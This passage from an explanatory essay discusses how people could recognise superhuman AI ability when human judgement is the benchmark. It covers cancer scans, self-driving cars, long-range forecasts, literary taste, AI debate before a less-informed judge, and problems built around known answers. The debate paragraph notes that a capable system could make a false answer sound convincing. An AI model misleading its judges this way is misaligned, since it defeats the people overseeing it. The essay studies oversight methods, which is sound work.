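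Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have cancer and doctors find 40 of them on the scans. A program finds those 40 and the other ten as well. If testers score the program against the doctors' diagnoses, the extra ten count as false alarms, while a program that copied the doctors would get a perfect score.

This error could eventually be corrected, because the ten patients would develop cancers that doctors can see. Manheim accepts this but doubts that anyone would go back and check. He thinks treatment is a harder case. If a system recommends a drug that doctors consider harmful, they will refuse to give it, so the drug will never be tested in patients the way AlphaGo's move 37 was tested in play.

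Even good outcome data may not show the full extent of an ability. Manheim says that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers, but that they also have to obey the speed limit. Their accident records would therefore reveal little about whether they could drive safely at twice that speed.

Manheim's argument is strongest when people's opinions are the only standard, and weaker when somebody can run an experiment. Doctors could assign patients at random to the program's treatment or the usual one and compare how long they lived, without understanding why either treatment worked. They would be right not to begin with a drug they believed to be dangerous, but they could begin with cases where they considered both treatments reasonable, and move on to more surprising recommendations if the program did well. Manheim himself expected people to notice superhuman ability in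 mathematics once a system could rigorously prove things that humans could not.

### Which fields are most exposed?

The problem is probably worst where results come late, happen only once or depend on what people value. A company that follows a system's advice and merges with a rival can't see what would have happened if it had refused. Governments can sometimes try a policy in a few towns first, but they can't test a peace treaty that way. Voters may also disagree about whether the outcome was good.

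Long-range forecasts can eventually be checked. If a system gives a 70% chance that a country's population will fall by 2060, people will have to wait decades for the result, and they will learn very little from a single outcome about whether 70% was a good estimate. They could score thousands of the same system's forecasts about next month, but to trust its forecasts for 2060, they would still have to assume that skill at forecasting a month ahead carries over to decades. The shipping firm made the same kind of assumption when it used chess to select its planners.

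Taste is even harder to judge, because people's reactions are most of what can be measured. If every reader hates a novel, it is hard to see what would justify calling it superhumanly good. But readers do change their minds. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly during Herman Melville's lifetime, and a test based on readers' opinions in 1851 would have underrated it. If an AI system's work anticipated such a change in taste, its first readers would rate it poorly.

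One partial remedy is to have two systems debate in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. But the models' main advantage was that they had read the story. Debate might help much less when a system reasons better than the judge, since a good debater can make a false answer sound right.

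Testers can also check whether a judging method works. They could ask amateur chess players to rank ten strong programs by studying their moves, some with a new aid and some without, and compare the rankings with the programs' Elo ratings. If the amateurs with the aid rank the programs more accurately, the aid helps people judge ability above their own, at least in chess. If they merely prefer the programs that play like amateurs, the method should not be used to judge a system's advice on foreign policy.

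Another approach is to start with an answer and build the problem around it. Someone who multiplies two large primes, for example, already knows the factors of the result. The harbour master could ask an engineer to draw up a week's schedule in which no ship waits, then give the program only the arrival times, tides and cranes. She would know that the best possible wait was zero, even if she couldn't have found the schedule herself. If the program left ships waiting for an hour on average, she would know that the average wait could be an hour shorter. If it cut the wait to zero in many such weeks, and those weeks were otherwise much like real ones, then the tides and cranes would probably account for most of the four-hour wait.
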